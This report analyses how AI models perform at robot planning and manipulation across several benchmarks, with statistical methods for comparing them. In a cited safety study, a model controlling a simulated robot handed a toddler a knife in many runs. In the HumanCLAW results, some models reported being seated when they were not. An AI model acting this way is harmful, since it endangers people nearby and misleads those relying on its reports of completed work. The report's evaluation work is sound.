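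Two of those six are ordinary chores. In one, the robot has to put one dish from the table into the dishwasher rack, and a dish reached the rack in only five of the 90 runs across all models. In the other, the robot has to move everything from a chair into the washing machine, and no model ended a run with any laundry in the drum.

A language model can easily write the short plan for either chore, but the abacus requires a correct sum before the robot moves a bead. The pattern suggests that control was the main obstacle, especially gripping flat or soft things and putting them into a confined space. But Artificial Analysis did not run a version in which software carries out the grasps, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the failure came from perception or planning.

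Misreading the scene can also make a robot dangerous. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always answered well in text. When controlling the robot, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often a robot would fail in a home.

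### EmbodiedLab: is it the plan or the hand?

EmbodiedLab, a simulated laboratory from October 2026 in which a robot arm carries out science experiments, can separate planning from control more directly. When the models had no ready-made skills, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra on 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol on 25.7%. The other four models succeeded on at most 8.6%. The tasks are solvable, since a program that Gao and colleagues wrote got all 30 experiments with a definite answer right.

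They then took five of the experiments and removed one part of the work at a time:

| What the model still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the method, operate the equipment, read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate and read, with the method supplied | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read, with every operation carried out for it | 90% | 80% | 70% |
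| Only read | 80% | 70% | 40% |

A written procedure with all the formulas did not help any of the three models, but having the operations carried out for them helped a great deal. On these five tasks, the models struggled with control. They already knew how to do the experiments, as expected for textbook exercises such as measuring the focal length of a lens.

All three models scored lower with both kinds of help than with the operations alone. Gao and colleagues observed that the models followed the supplied steps without adapting them. For example, they read a pointer before the tray had come to rest. With only five tasks, the drop may be partly due to chance, but it is a reason to be careful about giving detailed instructions to a robot that has to react to what it sees.

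The type of help matters too. Exact distances and collision-avoidance software changed success rates by at most 10 points across the full set of tasks. Ready-made skills for grasping and placing raised the four weaker models' success rates by 10 to 27 points. Errors in operating the equipment were the most common cause of failure for every model, accounting for 62% to 80% of failures.

Planning still limited the models on the five tasks that ask for the best possible result, such as building the bridge that carries the most weight. These tasks require a model to build several designs and compare them, but in 80% of runs the model measured at most one. Of the failed runs that ended before the time budget ran out, 51% had more than a third of it left. The strongest models also lost many otherwise good runs at the end, by misreading a digit or not putting the equipment back.

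### HomeBody and the limits of a demonstration

Many household robots use three layers. A vision-language model interprets the instruction, a second model trained on robot data turns images and subgoals into movement commands, and a controller carries out those commands while keeping the robot balanced. Huh, Gu and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech (2026) tested in *HomeBody* whether a strong general model makes the middle layer unnecessary. They connected Astra to a real Unitree G1 robot through a library of skills for navigating, picking up and placing objects, opening drawers and taking things out of them.

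The robot first explores an unfamiliar kitchen, with Astra choosing where to look. Astra then uses the recorded images and laser scans to build a simulated copy of the room, which serves as the robot's memory of things outside its view. In one demonstration, a person says that they forgot their medicine and asks the robot to fetch it and throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine is in a closed drawer, which the model finds from stored images. The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, hands over the medicine and discards the carton with its left. Each skill returns a success or failure signal, so the model can try again.

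This demonstrates planning and memory on hardware. It doesn't show that Astra can control a humanoid's hands, because the researchers built the skills. The clip of the robot taking an object from a drawer runs at up to 14 times normal speed, which shows how slow such robots are.

Building those skills is a large part of the work. Researchers from Nvidia and three universities tested 12 models on writing robot programs, and no model could write programs as reliable as those written by people in a single attempt. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, even the best models failed without human-designed building blocks.

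Keeping the trained middle layer can also work well. On RoboMME, a benchmark of object-handling tasks that depend on memory, one system has GPT-6 Astra choose each subgoal, a trained model called π0.5 carry it out, and a small third model check whether it is complete. The system succeeded in 79.13% of runs, 34.62 percentage points above the best earlier system without privileged information, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Astra peut-il résoudre RoboMME sans exploser le budget ?* (2026). It called Astra fewer than four times per run on average, which keeps the cost down. Because π0.5 controls the movement, the gain is mainly evidence about choosing subgoals and remembering what happened.

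HomeBody's kitchen runs and RoboMME's 79% are different kinds of evidence. A successful run on video proves a system can do something once, under conditions its makers chose. In a widely shared example, an OpenAI employee had Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the impressive version came after five iterations. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* warns that a task that looks solved in a demonstration may still be brittle in use. It found that navigation robots already work commercially, for example delivering food, while most household tasks have not reached that point.

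A tester can calculate how much a perfect record proves. If a robot succeeds in all n of its runs, and the runs are independent, the lowest true success rate that fits the record at the usual 95% level is:

lowest rate = 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all ten of its toy piano trials, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 74%. With a single successful filmed run, the rate could be as low as 5%, or lower still if the makers recorded several attempts and published the best.

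## Reading a ranking of models

A league table ranks models by a single number. The order may partly reflect chance, the choice of tasks, or limits that were tighter for some models than for others, though readers tend to take it as the finding. The Embodied Agent Arena of October 2026 is a good table to check by hand because Huang, Zhao and colleagues published results for each group of tasks as well as the totals.

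### Ten models on 339 tasks

In 660 of the Arena's 1,000 cases, the model answers a question about fixed inputs, such as one about spatial relations in a picture. The rest take place in simulators. They include 157 planning tasks from six sources, such as heating an object and putting it away, and 182 pass-or-fail manipulation tasks from 13 sources, most of which involve a robot arm. Each model attempted each of these 339 tasks once.

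GPT-4 was not among the ten models. *Embodied Arena* (2025) is a separate leaderboard with a nearly identical name, so scores from the two don't belong in one table.

Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the planning and manipulation scores. The intervals below and the statistical tests in the rest of the section are this report's calculations from the published counts.

| Model | Planning, 157 tasks | 95% interval | Manipulation, 182 tasks | 95% interval |
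|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 126 (80.3%) | 73–86% | 76 (41.8%) | 35–49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 110 (70.1%) | 62–77% | 80 (44.0%) | 37–51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 (63.7%) | 56–71% | 45 (24.7%) | 19–31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76 (48.4%) | 41–56% | 87 (47.8%) | 41–55% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 (48.4%) | 41–56% | 34 (18.7%) | 14–25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 70 (44.6%) | 37–52% | 36 (19.8%) | 15–26% |
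| Qwen 3.8 Max | 58 (36.9%) | 30–45% | 17 (9.3%) | 6–14% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 49 (31.2%) | 24–39% | 38 (20.9%) | 16–27% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 30 (19.1%) | 14–26% | 18 (9.9%) | 6–15% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 30 (19.1%) | 14–26% | 20 (11.0%) | 7–16% |

### The uncertainty in one score

A common way to calculate such an interval is the Wilson formula, where p is the success rate, n the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

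interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-6 Astra, p is 126 ÷ 157, or 0.803. The first two terms add up to 0.815, the part after the ± sign is 0.063, and the divisor is 1.024, so the interval runs from 0.733 to 0.857.

The formula treats the 157 tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar tasks. It covers luck in both the choice of tasks and the single run of each, but it can't separate the two. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, separated them by running each of seven models five times on 100 tasks. The choice of tasks left an uncertainty of 3.3 to 5.5 points either way, compared with 0.4 to 1.9 points from rerunning the models. If the same holds for planning in a simulator, the Arena lost little precision by running each task once, and extra money would be better spent on new tasks than on repeats.

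Scores for a single source are much less certain. Several of the Arena's sources have only ten tasks, and *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result out of ten. On RLBench, a set of robot-arm tasks, Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 8 of 10 (interval 49% to 94%) and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3 of 10 (11% to 60%). The intervals overlap even though the scores are 50 points apart. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that also uses ten runs per task, recommends at least 100 runs per task to resolve differences of less than 10 points.

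### Comparing two models on the same tasks

The intervals for Astra and Gemini 4 Argon overlap between 73% and 77%, but this overlap alone doesn't show that the difference could be due to chance. The uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two scores' uncertainties, because both scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once.

The two models also attempted the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. At least one of them completed 137 tasks. Since Astra completed 126, Gemini alone must have completed 11, and the other counts follow:

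| | Gemini 4 Argon completed it | Gemini 4 Argon failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra completed it | 99 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra failed | 11 | 20 |

McNemar's test, the usual paired test for pass-or-fail results, uses only the 38 tasks on which the two models' results differed, because the 119 tasks with the same result for both don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the 38 would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 27 to 11 would then occur about 1.4% of the time (p = 0.014, or 0.015 with a common approximation), so the lead is probably not due to chance.

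The size of the difference matters as well. With b and c as the two kinds of disagreement, its standard error is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n = √(38 − 16²/157) ÷ 157 = 0.038

Astra leads by 10.2 points, and 1.96 standard errors are 7.5 points, so the true lead is plausibly between about 3 and 18 points. Treating the scores as coming from different tasks would give a wider range, from about 1 to 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that technical reports give these paired differences with their standard errors when comparing models. Readers can't calculate these standard errors from the totals alone.

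Without paired trials, even large samples may not establish a ranking. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials per system. The same kind of calculation gives about 290 trials per system for 70% and 80%.

One weakness in the result for Astra and Gemini is that some tasks are closely related. Sixteen of the 157 are versions of one experiment on friction along a slope, of which Astra completed 15 and Gemini 11. A model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, so they provide less information than unrelated ones. Calculating the standard error from the Arena's 56 families of tasks instead of from single tasks widens the range for the lead only slightly, to about 2 to 19 points.

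The second is that ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a test that is wrong 5% of the time would still find about two "significant" differences. A strict correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 45, which gives about 0.001, and Astra's lead over Gemini doesn't meet that threshold. The correction is needed if someone chose to compare these two models because they came first and second, but not if they had planned the comparison beforehand. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalyzed nine language models' scores on the knowledge test MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were no longer significant after such a correction. Astra's lead of at least 50 tasks over the seven models from Opus 5.5 down easily meets the stricter threshold.

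### Which tasks are in the table

The Arena's planning tasks are less about homes than a reader might expect:

| Source | Type of task | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFRED | Household chores with images | 20 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| ALFWorld | Household chores with images | 20 | 14 | 16 | 6 |
| HumanCLAW | Walking to an object or sitting down on it | 13 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
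| VirtualHome | Short household activities, described in symbols | 21 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DiscoveryWorld | Small research projects, such as dating artifacts | 10 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| ScienceWorld | Science tasks described in text | 73 | 64 | 52 | 59 |

ScienceWorld supplies 46% of the tasks, so it strongly affects the total. Huang and colleagues checked this by removing ScienceWorld and VirtualHome, two sources without images on which every model scored highest or nearly so. On the remaining 63 tasks, Astra still led, completing 42 (66.7%), followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 38 (60.3%) and Claude Fable 5.1 with 21 (33.3%). The other seven models completed between 5 and 18. Every model's score fell, and Fable went from 6 percentage points behind Gemini to 27 behind.

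Astra's remaining lead of four tasks is too small to mean much. The source totals show that the models disagreed on at least eight of the 63 tasks, with at best a six-to-two split for Astra. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. The lead also comes entirely from DiscoveryWorld, which presents its research projects to the model as text and structured data.

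For a household robot, the results on household tasks matter more than the total. Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each completed 52 of the 74 tasks from ALFRED, ALFWorld, HumanCLAW and VirtualHome. Astra's entire 16-task lead over Gemini comes from the 83 tasks in ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld. The tie doesn't prove that the models are equal at household tasks, since the true gap could still be 10 points in either direction, but the Arena provides no evidence that Astra is the better planner for a home. Fable completed more science tasks than Gemini (66 to 58) but only 34 household tasks, so which of the two deserves second place depends on the mix of household and science tasks.

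### Weighting the sources

In manipulation, the choice of weights changes which model leads. The Arena's main score divides the total number of successes by 182, so a source with 50 tasks counts ten times as much as one with 5. The alternative is to average the success rates of the 13 sources.

| Source | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
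| VLABench | 25 | 19 | 16 |
| CLIPort | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| VIMA-Bench | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| RLBench | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| CALVIN | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| RoboCasa | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Six other sources together | 49 | 20 | 20 |
| Score over all tasks | | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Score with each source counting equally | | 44.5% | 47.4% |

Opus leads only because of RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots. Without that source, Gemini would lead by 66 tasks to 64. GPT-3 and GPT-4 also swapped ranks between the two datasets of *LoTa-Bench*.

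Neither weighting is correct in general. If every task counts equally, the ranking depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark's makers included. If every source counts equally, tasks from small sources get more weight, so one of robosuite's five tasks counts as much as ten RoboTwin tasks. A laboratory that owns a two-armed robot should look at the RoboTwin results and mostly ignore both averages.

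The difference between Opus and Gemini may not be real under either weighting. The paper doesn't list how often they disagreed on manipulation tasks, but its table implies that Opus won at least 17 tasks that Gemini lost, and Gemini won at least 10 that Opus lost. A 17-to-10 split gives p = 0.25, and any further disagreements would push p higher. These results therefore don't show which of the top two models is better at manipulation.

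Partial credit can help because each attempt provides more information. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that progress scores separated robot control programs in fewer trials than pass-or-fail scores did. In one case in the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), establishing a gap took 80 trials with pass-or-fail scoring and 18 with a graded score. But on four of the Arena's RoboCasa tasks, Gemini 4 Argon earned 83% of the credit for approaching, lifting and releasing objects, yet completed none of the tasks.

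### What the limits do to the score

The harness stops a run when the model reaches a limit on rounds, tokens, simulator steps or time. In each round, the model writes code, and the harness runs it and returns the results. Most of the planning sources allow 8 rounds and 320,000 tokens, but HumanCLAW allows 101 rounds and 2 million tokens. A planning score is therefore the share of tasks a model finishes within these limits, and different limits could change the ranking.

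Different limits can stop a run. In one ScienceWorld task, the model had to find an animal and take it to another room. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash spent three of its eight rounds looking around, searched for the literal word "animal", and ran out of rounds with 89 of its 100 simulator steps unused. Opus 5.5 recognized that a blue jay's egg counts as an animal and finished in 14 steps. In a BEHAVIOR-1K task that involves packing a toolbox, Gemini 4 Argon reached its token limit after 37.5 minutes of the 180 allowed. Usually, most of the tokens in a run are input that the model processes again at each decision. In seven HumanCLAW runs that Huang and colleagues examined, this repeated input made up more than 98% of the tokens, which puts long runs at a disadvantage even when each step adds little new text.

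Astra failed 11 tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, and it ran out of rounds on all 11, so it might complete some of them with more rounds. The total doesn't show whether a model was taking the wrong approach or was just slow.

For some manipulation tasks, the limits also differed between models. CALVIN asks for five goals in a row, such as fetching a block, stacking it and switching on a light:

| Models | Rounds | Tokens | Time |
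|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 16 | 640,000 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra and five others | 20 | 640,000 | 60 minutes |
| Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 4 Argon | 40 | 1,280,000 | 120 minutes |

The three models with the higher limits also received new camera images automatically in every round. Gemini completed four of the ten sequences and Astra three, but Gemini averaged about 27 rounds per sequence, more than Astra's limit allowed. DeepSeek needed 37 rounds for the only sequence it completed, so it would have scored zero under Astra's limit. Across all 182 manipulation tasks, Astra completed four fewer than Gemini, so the different limits on these ten sequences could have decided which of them came second.

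Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers, also varied. It was at maximum for GPT-6 Sol and high for Astra and Fable, but requests to models reached through a programming interface did not specify it. Astra therefore led Gemini with Astra at high effort and Gemini at Google's default effort.

### Syntax errors and wrong stops

A model can also lose points for reasons that have little to do with planning. On CALVIN, Qwen 3.8 Max produced an error in 103 of its 200 rounds, and in 95 of these the code had a syntax error, so the robot never moved. Fable had errors in 36 rounds, 34 of them from syntax. Neither model completed a sequence.

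Runs that failed after an execution error would not necessarily have succeeded with correct code. Of the 65 CALVIN runs (by all models) that contained an execution error, 62 later ran code without one, but only 3 went on to complete the sequence. Of the 30 runs with complete records and no errors, 24 still failed. In planning, Opus 5.5 had an execution error in 105 of its 157 runs and still completed 48 of those 105. It completed 28 of its 52 error-free runs, or 54%, still far below Astra's 80%. The error-free tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest, but malformed code seems to explain only a small part of the gap between the two models.

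Someone who wants to install the model in this harness should count all such errors, since a robot that stands still because of a missing bracket has failed. A comparison of planning ability should report them separately, or let the harness return malformed code for correction without using up a round.

Models can fail a task by reporting success too early or by not reporting it at all. In one HumanCLAW task, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek walked to a couch, issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped, but the checker found that neither was seated. In another, Qwen 3.5 27B reached the plant it was looking for but failed because it never declared that it had arrived. All ten models failed all eight sitting tasks, including five attempts in which Astra came within 20 centimeters of the seat and issued the command. The records don't show which condition was missing. A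 task that every model fails, or that every model completes, shifts all the scores without changing their order. The Arena's planning set has 15 tasks that every model failed and 8 that every model completed, so the ranking depends on the other 134.

Some failures come from the simulator's object names. DeepSeek washed a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub", but the goal required "BathtubBasin", and it ended with one of three conditions met. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, but detected that the goal was still unmet and moved the soap to the basin. The models differed in how they used feedback, but this is weak evidence about whether DeepSeek can identify where soap belongs.

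### One harness or several

The Arena tested each model in one harness per source. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined how far a ranking obtained that way applies to the models themselves. They analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks, mostly of programming, web browsing and similar computer work. Their measure of reliability, in simplified notation, is:

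reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + H/h + R/(t × h))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T is the variance from some models doing better on some tasks, H is the variance from some models doing better with some harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The number of tasks is t and the number of harnesses is h. A value of 1 means that the ranking would be the same with new tasks and harnesses.

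Suppose M is 1, T is 2, H is 0.5 and R is 3.3 (invented numbers). With 157 tasks and one harness, the reliability is 0.65. Infinitely many tasks in that one harness would raise it only to 0.67, because H/h stays at 0.5. Running the 157 tasks in four harnesses would raise it to 0.87.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular harness, had reliabilities from 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities from 0.15 to 0.84. Unlimited extra tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) argues more optimistically that the order of agents holds up better than their scores when testers use fewer tasks or a new harness. Both can be true, since a 30-point lead will survive changes that reverse a 4-point one. Nobody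 has run this analysis on the Arena, and robot simulators may behave differently from coding tests.

### Accepting or rejecting "model A plans better than model B"

The following checks are listed from easiest to hardest. A claim that fails any of the first three is not yet worth testing statistically.

1. Both models attempted the same tasks, and the report accounts for missing runs. The Arena has no records for Fable on nine manipulation tasks and counts them as failures. Leaving them out raises its score from 24.7% to 26.0%, and it stays in fourth place, so the gap is harmless here.
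2. The score measures planning. If the model also steered the gripper, the claim should be about the whole system.
3. The limits, images and reasoning effort were the same. If they were not, count only the successes that model A achieved within model B's limits.
4. A paired test on the tasks gives a p-value below 0.05, or below a stricter threshold if somebody chose the pair after seeing the table. If the authors publish only totals, look for the smallest possible number of disagreements in the results for each source.
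5. The low end of the interval for the difference is still large enough to matter. A lead that could be as small as 2 points is a poor reason to pay several times as much per task.
6. Model A still leads when every source counts equally and when the largest source is left out. Opus 5.5 fails both parts of this check against Gemini 4 Argon in manipulation, while Astra passes both in planning.
7. Model A leads on the tasks that resemble the intended job. Astra doesn't lead Gemini 4 Argon on the household tasks.
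8. A sample of model B's failures shows mistakes in the plan, and not mostly malformed code, exhausted limits or disputes about object names.
9. The lead appears in a second harness. Without one, the claim should name the harness.

If checks 1 to 4 hold but a later one fails, the claim usually needs narrowing rather than rejecting. For the Arena's top two models, the evidence supports this narrower claim: "With the Arena's harness and limits, GPT-6 Astra at high effort completed more of 157 mixed planning tasks than Gemini 4 Argon, and its whole lead came from science tasks."

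## Predicting physical success from language scores

Choosing a robot's planner by its scores on written tests is much cheaper than trying ten models on the robot. The choice is sound only if five things are true:

1. Models that answer questions better also plan better.
2. A robot can carry out a plan that is correct on paper.
3. A robot that succeeds at a task has understood the instruction.
4. A robot system improves when its builders use a model with better scores.
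5. A ranking from a simulator holds on real robots.

Each is partly true. Together they are good enough for ruling out weak models, but not for choosing between two strong ones.

### Question answering and planning

The Embodied Agent Arena tested the same ten models on questions and on tasks, which allows a direct check of whether question scores predict task success. Its spatial questions, such as comparing distances or working out how a camera moved, are the closest it has to a written test, although they come with pictures or video. The scores below are from Huang and colleagues. The ranks (in brackets) and the calculations based on them are this report's own.

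| Model | Spatial questions | Planning tasks | Manipulation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% (1) | 70.1% (2) | 44.0% (2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% (2) | 80.3% (1) | 41.8% (3) |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% (3) | 36.9% (7) | 9.3% (10) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% (4) | 48.4% (4.5) | 47.8% (1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.4% (5) | 48.4% (4.5) | 18.7% (7) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% (6) | 63.7% (3) | 24.7% (4) |
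| GPT-6 Sol | 60.7% (7) | 44.6% (6) | 19.8% (6) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% (8) | 31.2% (8) | 20.9% (5) |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.6% (9) | 19.1% (9.5) | 9.9% (9) |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 48.0% (10) | 19.1% (9.5) | 11.0% (8) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks, and n as the number of models:

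ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

For spatial questions and planning, the squared differences sum to 29, so ρ = 1 − 174 ÷ 990 = 0.82. For spatial questions and manipulation they sum to 82, so ρ = 0.50. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would give a ρ beyond about ±0.65 only 5% of the time. So the link with planning is probably real, but the link with manipulation could be chance.

Qwen 3.8 Max is the main exception. It answered 68.9% of the spatial questions correctly, close to Astra's 69.4%, but it completed 36.9% of the planning tasks, compared with Astra's 80.3%, and came last in manipulation. Huang and colleagues point out that a question comes with fixed observations, while a task also requires the model to choose actions, keep track of their effects and reach a required final state. Excluding Qwen 3.8 Max raises the correlation with manipulation from 0.50 to 0.82, so the apparent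 strength of the link depends heavily on this one model.

Even a correlation of 0.82 says little about two models with similar scores, because much of it comes from the gap between strong and weak models. The three open-weight models at the bottom of the table are at least nine points behind the others on spatial questions, and they also did worst at planning. Among the other seven models, the correlation with planning falls to 0.49, which could easily be chance. The ten models make 45 pairs, and the table below shows how often the better model on spatial questions was also better at the tasks:

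| Gap on spatial questions | Pairs | Also better at planning | Also better at manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5 points | 30 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| 5 points or less | 15 | 9 of 13 (2 ties) | 8 of 15 |

When two models were within five points of each other, the spatial score was no better than chance at predicting which would handle objects better.

Tests that resemble manipulation may predict it better. The Arena also measures how well a model marks the part of an object to use, such as the blade of a tool for cutting. The correlation with manipulation is 0.76 for the ranking on that test and 0.73 for the ranking on planning tasks. With only ten models, the difference between these correlations and 0.50 could be due to chance.

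### Correct plans that an arm can't follow

A model can identify the right actions and still propose movements that the robot can't make. *VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, without running a robot. It gave nine models three pictures of a simulated kitchen, an instruction and the robot's starting position. Each model had to write the whole task as 36 gripper positions, with the gripper's angle and the moments when it opens and closes.

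A program first checks whether these positions, in this order, would do the task. It then calculates how the arm's joints would have to move, and lowers the score if the arm can't follow the path or would hit something. The average score across the nine models and 50 tasks was 63.9 out of 100 with the first check alone and 37.7 with both. When the task was to turn a sink spout, GPT-6.1 Sol chose the right movement and scored 100 on the first check, but the second lowered its score to 10 because the arm could follow the path only poorly.

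The researchers also ran six of the models in the simulator. The models gave instructions to π0.5, a trained model that controlled the arm, and could revise the instructions along the way.

| Planner | Score on paper | Tasks completed in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46.3 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34.6 | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.3 | 32% |
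| GPT-6 Luna | 6.5 | 28% |

The two rankings are identical, which is strong evidence that a paper test can rank planners if it is similar enough to the job. The paper score predicts results on single tasks much less well. When one model completed a task and another failed it, the successful model had the higher paper score in only 62% of cases.

The controller explains part of this. Given only the instruction and no planner, π0.5 completed 21 of the 50 tasks (42%), more than it did with any of the three weakest planners. With Luna as the planner, it completed 14 tasks, 13 of which it also completed alone, so adding Luna gained one task and lost eight. Without the no-planner run for comparison, a reader might credit Luna with a 28% success rate that came almost entirely from the controller.

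### Succeeding without using the instruction

If a table holds one cup and one saucer, a robot can put the cup on the saucer without paying any attention to what it was told. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, call this low scene entropy, and built a benchmark that avoids it. Entropy measures how uncertain the task remains for someone who can see the scene but hasn't heard the instruction. With the same number of demonstrations for every task, it is:

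H = Σ (Kₛ ÷ K) × log₂ Kₛ

Kₛ is the number of tasks that share a starting scene, and K is the total number of tasks. RoboFollow has 75 tasks. Four of its starting scenes have 16 tasks each, one has 7 and one has 4:

H = (64 ÷ 75) × 4 + (7 ÷ 75) × 2.81 + (4 ÷ 75) × 2 = 3.78 bits

That is as uncertain as a choice among about 14 equally likely tasks. For LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, the uncertainty is 0.88 bits, equivalent to fewer than two equally likely tasks.

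Guo and colleagues tested nine robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Most were vision-language-action models, meaning vision-language models trained further on robot demonstrations. The researchers trained the policies on 50 demonstrations per task and tested them at four levels. Level 0 matches the training setup. Level 1 keeps the instruction but swaps the objects' positions. Level 2 keeps the objects in place but combines familiar words into a new instruction. Level 3 changes both the object positions and the instruction.

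The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, place or action, even if it then drops something. These are the intent scores of π0.5, which had the highest average of the nine:

| What the instruction tests | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations such as "to the left of" | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Color, size and shape | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
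| Route and final orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Order, "not" and "if" | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

An earlier version, π0, fell from 98.2% to 0% on relations when the objects swapped places. It had apparently learned where to reach for each instruction rather than what the words meant. These scores leave out clumsy movements, so the drop comes mostly from choosing the wrong action.

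The researchers also ran π0.5 with an empty instruction. On the relations tasks at level 0, its completion rate fell from 98.8% to 6.3%, about what a robot would score if it always did the same one of 16 tasks. This confirms that a robot can't pass RoboFollow from the pictures alone.

A high score on an easier benchmark is weaker evidence of understanding. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, trained a tiny model that can't read and gave it a number for each task instead of the instruction. It still succeeded in 92.4% to 100% of trials on the four LIBERO sets, and on three of them it was within one point of the best published result. A robot that understands language would also do well on LIBERO, so a high score doesn't show whether a robot understands its instructions, just as an EB-ALFRED score doesn't show whether GPT-4o uses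 its camera. The tiny model did much worse on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks, succeeding in 18.8% of trials, compared with 79.2% for the best published system.

All nine policies in RoboFollow learned from a small number of scenes, and training on more varied layouts might help. RoboFollow also didn't test general chat models, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 or its successors ignore instructions. It does show that a success rate doesn't measure language understanding unless the language was needed to do the task.

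### Building robot policies on better models

If language and vision scores carried over to robots, a policy built on a higher-scoring model should do better. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested this with nine open vision-language models. They added a small output module to each, less than 1% of its size, and trained all nine on the same robot data in the same way. They then compared each model's general score on question-answering benchmarks with the success of its policy on three sets of simulated tasks. The intervals are rough calculations from nine models:

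| Simulated tasks | Correlation with general scores | 95% interval | Best policy built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN | 0.84 | 0.4 to 0.97 | Qwen3-VL 2B |
| SimplerEnv | −0.36 | −0.8 to 0.4 | Kosmos-2 |
| LIBERO | −0.19 | −0.8 to 0.5 | Qwen3-VL 2B |

Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine models, came last on CALVIN but first on SimplerEnv, where the largest, Qwen3-VL 30B, came last. The negative correlations have wide intervals, so they don't show that better models make worse robots. Each policy also had only 96 trials on SimplerEnv, so a ten-point difference could be chance. The general scores are approximate too, because the researchers had to estimate those of Kosmos-2 and the two PaliGemma models from a few specialized tests.

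Training a model to answer questions about robots didn't improve the policy built on it either, whichever question set was used. Training on one set raised Qwen2.5-VL 3B's score on the matching questions by 60%, but the policy then completed an average of 3.76 of CALVIN's five consecutive tasks, slightly fewer than the 3.86 it completed without that training. Some general training is essential. A policy with the same design that started from random parameters completed only 1.38 tasks.

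In *RoboFollow*, Guo and colleagues asked two vision-language models 20 questions about objects, colors and positions. The model inside π0.5, after training on the benchmark, got 3 right, and Qwen3-VL 4B got 19 right. But the policy they built on Qwen3-VL 4B had intent scores of 67.9% at level 0 and 6.3% at level 1 on the color, size and shape tasks, compared with 93.6% and 75.7% for π0.5. This isn't a clean comparison of the two language models, because π0.5 had already had extensive training for robot control. It does show that a model can describe a scene correctly while a policy built on it makes little use of that knowledge to control the arm.

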